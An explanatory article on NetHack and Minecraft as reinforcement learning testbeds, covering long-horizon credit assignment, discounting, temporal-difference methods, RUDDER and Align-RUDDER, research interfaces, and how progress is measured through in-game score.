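# NetHack and Minecraft as tests of long-horizon credit assignment and generalisation in reinforcement learning

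## What are NetHack and Minecraft, and why are agents trained in them?

NetHack and Minecraft are video games that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game displayed in text characters. Minecraft is a three-dimensional game about gathering, building and survival, with more than 100 million active players. Both generate a new world for every game. Getting an advanced tool in Minecraft takes thousands of actions, and winning NetHack takes tens of thousands. Researchers use the games to study credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, and generalisation, or acting well in situations that did not occur in training.

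### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and an environment responds to them. The environment's state is a complete description of it at a given moment. In NetHack, the state includes the layout of the levels, the position of every monster and the contents of the hero's bag. In the standard notation, set out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), the agent is in state $S_t$ at step $t$ and selects an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. Chance can affect which state comes next, so $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent usually starts without knowing these probabilities and has to learn from what happens.

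The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, and not just on the next step. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-t} R_{i+1}$$

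The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the return. Over thousands of steps, the same multiplication can shrink a reward almost to nothing, which is one reason credit assignment is hard.

Since the future is uncertain, an agent can only estimate its return. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Values depend on the policy as well as the state. For example, three logs of wood in Minecraft are worth a great deal to a player who goes on to make tools from them, but nothing to one who wanders about until the game ends.

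Both games are also partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations leave out much of the game's state. NetHack shows only what the hero can see or has already seen, while doors and passages may be hidden and monsters can move while out of sight. Minecraft shows a first-person view, so the player can't see ore behind rock. The right action may depend on something that left the screen long ago, so agents for these games usually carry some form of memory from step to step.

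### A game of NetHack

NetHack is a roguelike, a type of turn-based game named after an earlier dungeon game, Rogue. The player moves a hero, shown as @, across a grid of tiles. Letters represent monsters, and punctuation marks represent objects and parts of the dungeon, such as > for a staircase down. Before play begins, the player chooses one of thirteen roles, such as valkyrie, wizard or tourist, along with a race and a moral alignment, or lets the game assign them at random. These determine the hero's starting items and how some of the dungeon's inhabitants react to the hero.

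The aim of NetHack is to find the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels, then carry it out again. The way out ends in five especially dangerous levels, the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane. On the Astral Plane, the hero offers the Amulet to a god and becomes a demigod. Players call this ascension, and it is the only way to win. When the hero dies, the game is over, and the next one starts at the top of a different dungeon with nothing carried over. Players can't wait in a safe corner indefinitely, because the hero grows hungry and eventually starves. Monster corpses are a steady source of food, but some are poisonous, old ones rot, and a hero who overeats can choke to death.

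Much of NetHack's difficulty comes from how its items, monsters and terrain interact. The game has over 450 items and 580 types of monster. *The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, illustrates these interactions with Medusa's Island, which every hero has to get past. The water around the island rusts metal weapons and armour and wipes the writing from scrolls, and a kraken in it can seize and drown the hero. A can of grease protects metal from rust, makes a bag waterproof and keeps the kraken from gripping greased armour. If the can is cursed, though, the grease goes on the hero's hands and their weapon slips out. The hero can also freeze the water by magic and walk across. On the island, Medusa's gaze kills at once unless the hero covers their eyes with a towel, and a mirror turns the gaze back on her. A player who picked up a towel many levels earlier and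 kept it has a way through that another player lacks, although nothing in the game marked picking it up as important.

NetHack games are also very long. According to Küttler and colleagues, an expert's winning game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns, and the average winning game can easily last hundreds of thousands, or several days of play. They estimate that this is one or two orders of magnitude longer than games of StarCraft and Dota 2, which also have long episodes and have been used to train agents. People often need years to become good at NetHack, and most rely on guides written by other players. But by October 2020, the longest recorded streak for the 3.6 series of the game on the main public server was 61 wins. Although the best players may have picked favourable characters, a streak that long means that bad luck with the dungeon explains few defeats at the highest level,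 and that an agent has a great deal of skill to learn.

### A game of Minecraft, and the way to a diamond

A Minecraft world is made of cubic blocks about a metre across, most of which the player can break, carry and place elsewhere. In survival mode, the usual setting for research, the player starts empty-handed in a random place, gathers materials, and has to cope with hunger and with monsters that appear at night. The game has no score or story. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) note in *MineRL* that players instead set their own goals, which form hierarchies because most items require other items first. They count 371 items linked in this way and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to obtain them all.

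Most research on long tasks in Minecraft concentrates on one path through the web, the path to a diamond. It has twelve items.

| Item | How the player gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree for about three seconds | Planks |
| Planks | One log makes four | Sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe |
| Sticks | Two planks make four | Handles for every pickaxe |
| Crafting table | Four planks | Making pickaxes and a furnace |
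| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks | Mining stone |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
| Stone pickaxe | Three cobblestones and two sticks | Mining iron ore |
| Furnace | Eight cobblestones | Smelting |
| Iron ore | Mine it with the stone pickaxe | Iron ingots |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace, with fuel | Iron pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots and two sticks | Mining diamonds |
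| Diamond | Mine it with the iron pickaxe, deep underground | The goal |

The order is nearly fixed. A player can build the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe, but cannot get cobblestone by digging with bare hands. Quantities matter as much as order. The crafting table, the wooden pickaxe and the six sticks needed for all three pickaxes take eleven planks, or three logs, without counting fuel. A player with only two logs gets eight planks and cannot finish the wooden pickaxe, since the table, the pickaxe and its sticks take nine. Even with three logs, a player can run short much later. If the player burns the remaining planks in the furnace before making the last two sticks, there is iron but no handle for the pickaxe, and the player must go back for wood. The iron pickaxe also requires a crafting table, so the player must carry the first one along, return to it, or use four more planks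 to make another.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed proficient human players on these steps, counting 20 actions per second. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, wooden tools after 1,390 actions and stone tools after 2,790. The next goal after the diamond is a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and two sticks and usually took these players more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Players spend most of that time getting iron and diamonds. Iron is about 20 times as common as diamond, which lies at depths where lava and monsters can kill the player and destroy everything collected so far.

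Minecraft has no built-in reward, so researchers have to add one, and their choice changes the learning problem. In the best-known version of the task, ObtainDiamond, the agent receives a reward the first time it obtains each item on the path, with larger rewards for later items. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent built for that task, points out that further copies of an item earn no reward even though the agent needs them. The agent is therefore rewarded for only the first log and the first of the eleven cobblestones. The other copies prove useful only later, when the agent has enough material for the next tool. Baker and colleagues instead gave one eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a similar change, with a reward for every needed copy. These rewards immediately follow the actions that earn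 them, so the designer has already done by hand some of the credit assignment that the task was supposed to test.

### Why a new world for every game matters

In both games, an algorithm uses random numbers to lay out the terrain or dungeon, a method called procedural generation. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices, so a different seed gives a different world. The importance of procedural generation for research is clearest by comparison with the Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s, which were previously the standard test of reinforcement learning.

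Most learning methods failed for years at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards. When Küttler and colleagues wrote, the strongest approach was Go-Explore, which relied on the game starting the same way every time and responding identically to identical inputs. Such an agent can store a list of moves that leads to a distant room, replay the list to get back there, try a few random moves, and keep the longer list if it got any further. Eventually it has a sequence of button presses that gets a high score, and it could play that sequence without seeing the screen. Later Atari experiments often add "sticky actions", which occasionally repeat the previous action at random. This makes exact replay unreliable, but the layout of the rooms is still the same in every game.

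In NetHack, a memorised list of moves fails as soon as the dungeon's layout differs from the one it was learned in. Attacks and searches also have random outcomes, even within a single dungeon, so an agent is very unlikely to meet the same situation twice. Minecraft varies on a larger scale. An agent in the ObtainDiamond task faces what *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* calls "a virtually infinite number of levels".

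The rules stay the same from one game to the next. A stone pickaxe mines iron in every Minecraft world, and the Oracle, a character in NetHack, always lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. NetHack guides for human players explain how monsters and objects behave instead of listing moves, because no list would work twice. An agent trained on enough different seeds also has to learn how the game behaves, but an agent trained on only a few can memorise those particular worlds.

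### How an agent plays: the research interfaces

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), released in 2020, connects the unmodified game to learning programs through Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a 21-by-79 grid with one number for each map tile, and each number can take nearly 6,000 values. It also receives the hero's position, health, hunger and other statistics, the game's latest text message, and a list of what the hero is carrying. The agent then picks one of 93 actions. Sixteen are movements, eight by a single tile and eight that run in one direction until the hero meets something. The other 77 are commands such as eat, kick, read and pray.

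A single decision step in NetHack can span many game turns or none. Running across a long room takes one decision and many turns, while paging through a menu takes several decisions and no game time. Any figure for how long an agent played therefore needs a unit. The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) comes with seven smaller tasks, including finding the staircase, finding food, collecting gold and reaching the Oracle, because its designers considered winning the game out of reach for the foreseeable future.

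Agents play an older version of NetHack than the current one. NLE started from version 3.6.6, and the continued *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)* project uses 3.6.7. The NetHack DevTeam (2026), the volunteers who maintain the game, released NetHack 5.0.0 on 2 May 2026, with more than 3,100 fixes and changes according to LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026). Scores on the old version may not hold on the new one.

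Minecraft has had several interfaces for agents, each built on earlier work. Microsoft released Malmo in 2016. Microsoft Research describes it as a modification to the Java version of the game, together with code that lets an agent sense and act. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues write in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* that they chose Minecraft for its complex three-dimensional worlds and the variety of things to do in them. However, much of the early research used small, closed maps or limited movement to two dimensions, because learning methods could not handle the full game.

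MineRL, released in 2019, put agents in full-sized random worlds and offered a set of tasks and a dataset of more than 500 hours of human play, or over 60 million pairs of a game state and the player's action. The ObtainDiamond task comes from the accompanying contest. Its rules, set out in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019), give the agent 18,000 frames, or 15 minutes of game time. The organisers judged it practically impossible to find a diamond in that time by acting at random. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *MineDojo* on MineRL's code, gave all tasks the same observations and actions, and made two more realms of the game available, the Nether and the End. They also wrote more than 3,000 tasks. A program can check success in about half of them, including the diamond task. The rest, such as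 building a haunted house, need a human judge or a trained model to assess the result.

These interfaces differ most in their actions, so "finding a diamond" refers to tasks of quite different difficulty. MineRL lets an agent craft an item with a single command. Baker and colleagues gave their agent a human player's mouse and keyboard, so it had to open a menu and drag items into the right slots. With these controls, cutting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent already stands in front of a tree. If a beginner agent presses the attack key at random half the time, its chance of pressing it 60 times in a row is $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) avoided this obstacle by changing how blocks break. They also allowed 36,000 steps per game, twice the competition's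 limit.

### What each game costs to run

NetHack takes little computing power to simulate, since it has hardly any physics and draws symbols instead of images. In a 60-second test on a laptop in 2020, with actions chosen at random, the NetHack Learning Environment ran about 14,400 steps per second, while a Minecraft navigation task from MineRL ran about 60. One copy of NetHack would therefore take about 19 hours to run a billion steps, which is how many Küttler and colleagues used to train each of their first agents, while one copy of the Minecraft task would take more than six months. Training is slower than simulation alone because the agent's neural network also has to run and learn. Even so, Meta AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reported training at hundreds of millions of steps a day on a single high-end graphics processor.

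Küttler and colleagues attribute the early emphasis on human demonstrations in Minecraft to the amount of computation needed to run the game. The MineRL contest made this limit part of its task by asking for agents that learn from few steps with the help of recorded human play. As a result, success in Minecraft has often reflected what an agent learned from human players as well as from rewards. Computing demands no longer rule out learning from rewards alone. Hafner and colleagues trained their agent without human data on one graphics processor in nine days.

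### The case for open-ended games

Küttler and colleagues argue that fast environments were too simple to occupy researchers for long, while complex ones such as StarCraft II were too expensive for most laboratories. NetHack is both fast and complex, and unlike Minecraft it has a clear final goal. To win, an agent has to fight, find food, manage its possessions and cast spells, and these skills depend on one another at several levels. Küttler and colleagues expected this to encourage work on long-term planning and on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent selects behaviours that last many steps and another carries them out. They also thought the written guides and the public archive of more than five million human games could be useful.

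Klissarov and colleagues give both games as examples of where hierarchical methods should be expected to help. They expect these methods to suit long tasks with many different goals that share parts, because an agent can learn a behaviour once and reuse it. In NetHack, a player decides how to survive the next few turns and also how to prepare for levels that are hours away, so an agent must assign credit to actions taken long before their results appear. In Minecraft, a player chops a tree to make a tool or a shelter, and the recipes themselves form a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues also warn that difficulty alone is no reason to use a hierarchy. It may bring no benefit in a complex environment without repeated structure, and for a single narrow task the effort of learning it may outweigh the gain.

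That warning applies to much Minecraft research. The game is open-ended, but ObtainDiamond is one fixed goal with one known path, and an agent that masters it may not be able to do anything else. A broad collection of tasks like MineDojo's is therefore a better test of reusable skills than ObtainDiamond alone.

Both games make many demands at once, which makes them attractive as tests but also means that a low score alone does not identify credit assignment as the cause. An agent that never gets past Medusa in NetHack may have failed to connect picking up a towel with surviving thousands of turns later. It may also never have tried putting the towel on, forgotten that it had one, or died of something else on the way down. Human players rarely have to discover the trick, because they can read about it in a guide.

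## Why is it hard to credit an action for a reward thousands of steps later?

In 1961, Marvin Minsky posed the problem of temporal credit assignment, which he described as dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience.

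An action can be optimal without helping to earn the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a task in which the first action alone determines whether the agent gets the reward. After a correct first action, every later action is optimal because none can change the outcome. An agent that repeats whatever it did in a successful game will therefore pick up many habits that did not contribute to the success.

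The usual measure of an action's influence is its advantage, the difference between the average return after that action and the average return from the same state under the agent's current policy:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average choice, and training makes such actions more likely. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, split the advantage up by delay. In the notation used here, the effect of an action on the reward that arrives $k$ steps after the next one is

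$$\chi_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] - \mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1} \mid S_t = s]$$

and the advantage is the discounted sum of these effects, $\sum_k \gamma^k \chi_k(s,a)$. Suppose a NetHack agent receives a reward for getting past Medusa. For the action of picking up a towel, $\chi_k$ is close to zero for thousands of steps and then positive at the delays at which heroes usually reach her island. The agent has to estimate that small, distant difference from games that also differ in thousands of other ways.

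### Delay, sparse reward and irrelevant actions

Delay is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Often there is a delay because the agent must take other actions before the outcome can occur. In a common test task, the agent must pick up a key to open a door later, much as a Minecraft player must make a wooden pickaxe long before an iron one. In other tasks, the early action has already determined the outcome, and the agent only has to wait to see it.

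Sparse reward is a different problem from delayed reward, though Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse the two. An agent scored only at the end of each game has a delayed reward, but the reward is not sparse if the score usually depends on how the agent played. An untrained agent looking for a diamond in Minecraft faces both problems, because the reward is thousands of steps away and random actions almost never obtain it.

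The actions between a useful action and its reward make credit assignment harder even when they have no effect. Many learning methods use closeness in time as a substitute for cause, so they give most of the credit to the agent's most recent actions. If an agent picks up a key, wanders for several hundred moves and then happens to walk through the door it unlocks and gets a reward, such a method gives the wandering more credit than picking up the key. When a Minecraft player finds a diamond after 20 minutes, jumping, looking around and digging up dirt can also receive credit, even if they didn't help.

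Credit can be even harder to assign when there are several ways to reach the same outcome. In NetHack, a towel makes little difference against Medusa if the hero already carries a mirror, so its average effect over many games is smaller than its effect for a hero with no alternative.

An agent cannot learn which actions led to success until it has succeeded at least once. Pignatelli and colleagues therefore distinguish exploration, which has to produce the first successes, from credit assignment, which has to learn from them. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Common algorithms often fail to learn from a few isolated successes. One example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Replaying the successful episodes more often helps a great deal, which suggests that finding a reward once is not enough. Nobody knows what fraction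 of episodes must succeed for a given method to learn from them, and Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that this fraction would be a good measure of the method.

### Monte Carlo returns and temporal-difference learning

The most direct way to judge an action is to wait until the game ends, add up the rewards that followed, and compare this total, called the return, with what the agent expected. This Monte Carlo method needs no theory of which actions mattered, and its estimates are right on average. However, each return also depends on every later action and random event, so a single return is very weak evidence about one early action.

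Later rewards add noise to the return, which makes the effect of a single action harder to measure. Suppose an action adds exactly 1 to the return, while each of the next 10,000 rewards varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. To measure the action's effect with a standard error of 0.5, an agent would need about 80,000 games with the action and 80,000 without it. If only 100 rewards followed the action, 800 games of each kind would be enough.

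Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using a learned estimate of the value function, written $V$. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new state:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The result, $\delta_t$, is the temporal-difference error. Suppose a NetHack agent values its position at 10, opens a door and sees a room that it values at 12. Ignoring discounting, the error is +2, and the agent can credit opening the door immediately, so the randomness of the remaining game no longer affects the calculation. But the 12 is only an estimate, and if the room contains a soldier ant that will kill the hero, the agent has wrongly credited opening the door.

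Choosing between the two methods therefore means trading variance against bias. Monte Carlo estimates have high variance, meaning they scatter widely around the right answer. Temporal-difference estimates scatter much less, but they have a systematic error, or bias, as long as $V$ is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful, because more data reduces variance, whereas a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

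Their own method, generalised advantage estimation, lies between the two. An agent can add up the actual rewards for one step, two steps or any other number before it falls back on $V$ for the rest. The method takes a weighted average of all these estimates, in which each longer one counts for $\lambda$ times as much as the one before, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

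$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k \, \delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error remains, which gives plain temporal-difference learning. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the Monte Carlo return minus $V(S_t)$. Schulman and colleagues taught simulated robots to walk and stand up, in episodes of at most 2,000 steps (20 seconds of simulated time), and usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99.

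With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on a later error is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda \approx 0.949$ for each step of delay. It falls to about 0.005 after 100 steps and about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ after 1,000. A single update therefore can't carry credit directly from a diamond back to the first log, and credit over that distance has to pass through the value function $V$.

### What discounting does over thousands of steps

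The discount factor shrinks distant rewards even if the agent estimates everything perfectly, because a reward $n$ steps away has weight $\gamma^n$. The last row below shows the delay for a diamond pickaxe in Baker and colleagues' timings of human players.

| Delay in steps | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.9995$ | $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
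| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 | 0.37 |
| 24,000 | 0.00000000004 | 0.000006 | 0.09 |

With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 1,000 that arrives after 10,000 steps has a discounted value of 0.045. An agent that maximises its discounted return would choose a reward of 1 on the next step instead. Better credit assignment would not change this choice, because it is already optimal under the discounted objective.

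Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives an action more credit for distant rewards, but it also brings back the variance that discounting had removed. Schulman and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as a setting that controls this tradeoff. Effects that arrive much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after an action drop out of the estimate, along with their noise. That distance is 1,000 steps for $\gamma = 0.999$, 2,000 for 0.9995 and 10,000 for 0.9999. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that a PPO agent's performance in NetHack rose with $\gamma$ up to 0.9995 and collapsed above it.

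### Passing credit back in stages

A learned value function lets an agent connect distant events without comparing them directly. A Minecraft agent that has mined a few diamonds first learns that standing near a diamond with an iron pickaxe has a high value. Later it learns that owning an iron pickaxe is valuable, because the pickaxe often leads to that situation. From then on, crafting the pickaxe immediately produces a positive temporal-difference error, even in a game where the agent falls into lava five minutes later. The value of the pickaxe then makes iron ingots valuable, and so on back to chopping the first tree.

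Schulman and colleagues show that if the value function $V$ is exactly right, an action's entire expected effect appears in the temporal-difference error of that same step, which removes the delay. In practice, value functions are inexact, and over thousands of steps their errors are a serious problem.

One problem is that learning from a distant reward can be slow. Suppose an agent must pass through a chain of 10,000 states to reach a single reward at the end, and it starts with all values at zero and makes one-step updates as it plays. Its first successful game changes only the value of the last state. Each later success reaches one state further back, so the first state's value stays at zero until the 10,000th success. Longer estimates (a $\lambda$ above 0) and neural networks that treat similar states alike both speed this up. But *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018)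 proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

The stages also don't change the discount. When $\gamma = 0.999$, even a perfect value function weights a diamond 24,000 steps away by only $4 \times 10^{-11}$, and a neural network's ordinary errors are far larger.

Finally, the value function can only pass credit through differences that the agent perceives. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, existing NetHack agents have tended not to receive the hero's inventory in their observations. Unless such an agent remembers picking up a towel, it can't distinguish a hero who has one from a hero who doesn't. $V$ then can't be higher for the hero with the towel, so it can't pass credit for a later reward back to the action of picking it up.

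Rewards for milestones avoid much of this problem. If making stone tools earns a reward, that reward comes only about 1,400 steps after the wooden pickaxe at the pace of Baker and colleagues' median player. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward at that distance keeps about a quarter of its weight. This is why most successful diamond agents, including Hafner and colleagues', received such rewards. However, somebody has to know the milestones beforehand. That is easy for a diamond, since the recipes are public, but much harder for NetHack, where an item's usefulness depends on what the hero meets later.

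### Decision steps are not game turns

All these calculations are based on the number of decisions the agent makes, so a game's length in turns is a poor guide to how many decisions separate an action from its reward.

Matthews and colleagues trained NetHack agents with access to the full set of keys, and the agents learned to exploit one of the game's shortcuts. Typing 9 twice and then one more key makes the hero wait and heal for 99 turns. The agent therefore makes three decisions between choosing to rest and the next fight, instead of the 99 it would need if it ordered each turn of waiting separately. In the extreme case of a hero passing 10,000 turns entirely in this way, the agent would make about 303 decisions, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ a reward at the end would keep 74% of its weight instead of 0.0045%. Matthews and colleagues remark that the full set of keys therefore makes long-term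 credit assignment somewhat easier.

Menus have the opposite effect. An agent that opens and closes them without doing anything makes no progress in the game, but each of these decisions counts as a step and further discounts later rewards.

In Minecraft, the number of decisions depends mostly on the interface. Baker and colleagues' agent chooses an action 20 times a second, once per frame, while earlier agents acted less often. An agent that kept each action for four frames would make 6,000 decisions in 20 minutes instead of 24,000. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the weight of the final reward would rise from $4 \times 10^{-11}$ to 0.0025. Two agents can therefore play for the same length of time but face very different credit assignment problems. Options, which let an agent choose a behaviour lasting many steps, are meant to shorten the chain of decisions.

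### RUDDER: moving the reward to the action that earned it

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) moves the reward, whereas the methods so far leave it in place and try to carry information back from it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER for tasks where the reward arrives at the end of an episode, and they used no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

RUDDER works on complete episodes. It stores those with unexpected delayed rewards and uses them to train an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences. At every step, the network has to predict the total return of the whole episode from what has happened so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

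$$R^{\text{new}}_{t+1} = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Suppose an agent must fetch a key and open a door to get a reward of 1 at the end of a game. The prediction is 0.1 at the start, rises to 0.5 when the agent takes the key, and rises to 1 when it opens the door. The agent then receives 0.1 at the start, 0.4 for taking the key, 0.5 for opening the door, and nothing for the wandering in between. If it takes the key and then falls into a pit, the prediction drops from 0.5 to 0 and the agent receives −0.5 for the fall. It still receives 0.4 for taking the key, even though the game ended badly.

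The new rewards add up to the original return, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. A correction at the end makes up for any error in the last prediction. Since every episode keeps the same total, the best policy for the new rewards is also the best for the original ones, although a poor redistribution may slow learning. With a perfect redistribution, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge each action by its average immediate reward.

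Later observations can hide which action led to the reward. A Minecraft player who has made an iron pickaxe carries it in every later frame, so a network could predict success from the last frame without assigning any credit to the crafting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They reduce the problem by giving the network the differences between successive states, in which the pickaxe shows up only when the player gets it.

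RUDDER had a large advantage in small artificial tasks. In one, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two mattered. The right opening lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right opening much faster than temporal-difference methods did, and the gap grew exponentially with the delay. The results were more modest on Atari, where adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23, with clear gains in games with long delays such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. They cut the Atari episodes into chunks of 500 frames, while the route to a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft is almost 50 times as long.

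Other researchers have since tried simpler ways of dividing up the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that learns a reward for each step by requiring the rewards in random parts of an episode to match the total.

### Align-RUDDER and the diamond

RUDDER needs successful episodes to learn from, and an untrained agent in Minecraft has none. Human players can supply some, but usually too few to train RUDDER's LSTM. In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins or genes have in common. They reasoned that players who reach the same goal by the same strategy will share the steps that matter and differ in the rest.

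The method has five steps:

1. **Turn each demonstration into a sequence of events.** An algorithm groups similar changes between successive states. In Minecraft this gave 19 kinds of event, all of them changes in the player's inventory, such as gaining a log.
2. **Decide how much each match is worth.** Lining up an event with the same event in another demonstration scores $1/p$, where $p$ is that event's share of all events. An event that makes up half of the demonstrations scores 2 and one that makes up 2% scores 50, so rare events count for more. Lining up two different events usually costs a small penalty.
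3. **Align the demonstrations.** A standard biology program inserts gaps into the sequences so that as many valuable events as possible line up.
4. **Build a profile.** For every position in the alignment, the profile records how often each event occurs there and gives each event a score.
5. **Redistribute the reward.** After each step, the method aligns the agent's own events with the profile. The new reward is proportional to the rise or fall in the alignment score, and a correction at the end again keeps the total equal to the original return.

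Patil and colleagues first compared alignment with the LSTM on a small task in which an agent had to collect a key and open a chest. After training on two, five or ten episodes, alignment picked out the important actions 96% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the LSTM.

For Minecraft they used the ObtainDiamond task but removed its milestone rewards, so that only the diamond earned a reward. The dataset held 117 demonstrations, and they aligned the ten shortest of the 67 that reached a diamond. Positions in the profile with a high redistributed reward became sub-goals, which divided the route into 31 sub-tasks. Each sub-task had its own agent, which first learned to predict the human players' actions (behavioural cloning) and then practised in the game with PPO. A main agent activated them in the order given by the alignment, but could depart from it. Training stayed within the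 MineRL contest's limit of 8 million steps.

The finished system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, partly because it had to complete 31 sub-tasks in sequence and failing any one ended the attempt. If the sub-tasks were equally hard and independent, that result would mean about an 80% success rate on each. With 50% on each, Patil and colleagues calculate, the system would find a diamond about once in two billion attempts. Success rates also fell on the later sub-tasks, which had fewer demonstrations to learn from and which an agent could practise only after completing all the earlier ones.

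Align-RUDDER found the milestones by itself, whereas designers chose them for most other agents built to obtain a diamond. But it then solved 31 short problems, and no single learner linked the diamond to collecting the first log. It also learned from demonstrations by human players, who had already done the exploring. Minecraft's recipes suit the method unusually well because they require every successful player to take nearly the same steps. Patil and colleagues warn that alignment may fail when the demonstrations follow different strategies or contain many more than 20 kinds of event, and winning games of NetHack are likely to do both.

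Later agents have outperformed Align-RUDDER at obtaining diamonds. In 2022, Baker and colleagues reported the first agent to craft diamond tools, after training it on about 70,000 hours of online video. In 2023, Hafner and colleagues' agent found diamonds without human demonstrations. But both agents received rewards for intermediate milestones, so neither had to learn from the diamond reward alone.

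## How is progress measured in games that agents rarely finish?

The obvious measure of a NetHack agent is whether it wins the game, or ascends, which a program can easily detect. Küttler and colleagues would call their environment solved once an agent ascends ten times in a row on unseen seeds, with a random role, race, alignment and gender. Even an agent that won 90% of its games would pass this test only about a third of the time, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

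Agents win so rarely, however, that ascension can't be used to rank them. An agent that starves on the first level gets the same result as one that dies forty levels further down, and from 1,000 test games without a win we can conclude only that the agent probably wins fewer than 3 games in 1,000. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that ascension is also too rare to provide a usable learning signal on its own. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, but an agent can increase each of them without getting much closer to winning.

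### In-game score

NetHack keeps a running score, and in the NetHack Learning Environment's score task the agent's reward at each step is the change in that score. Fandom's NetHack wiki lists what counts:

- Killing a monster adds four times the experience points that the monster is worth.
- Identifying a potion, scroll or wand by using it adds 10 points.
- Reaching dungeon level $D$ adds $50(D-1)$ points, plus 1,000 for each level beyond the twentieth, up to 10,000.
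- Each gold piece beyond the starting amount adds one point, less 10% if the hero dies.
- Ascending doubles the total, and the hero's valuables then add more.

Küttler and colleagues recommend score as a sensible measure of gradual progress, and ask researchers to report its average over 1,000 games on unseen seeds. But score is a weak indicator of how close an agent is to winning. The lowest possible winning score is 24,400, which comes entirely from depth. A hero who reaches level 45 gets $50 \times 44 + 10{,}000 = 12{,}200$ points, and ascending doubles them. The wiki also records a win with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number that fits in a signed 64-bit integer.

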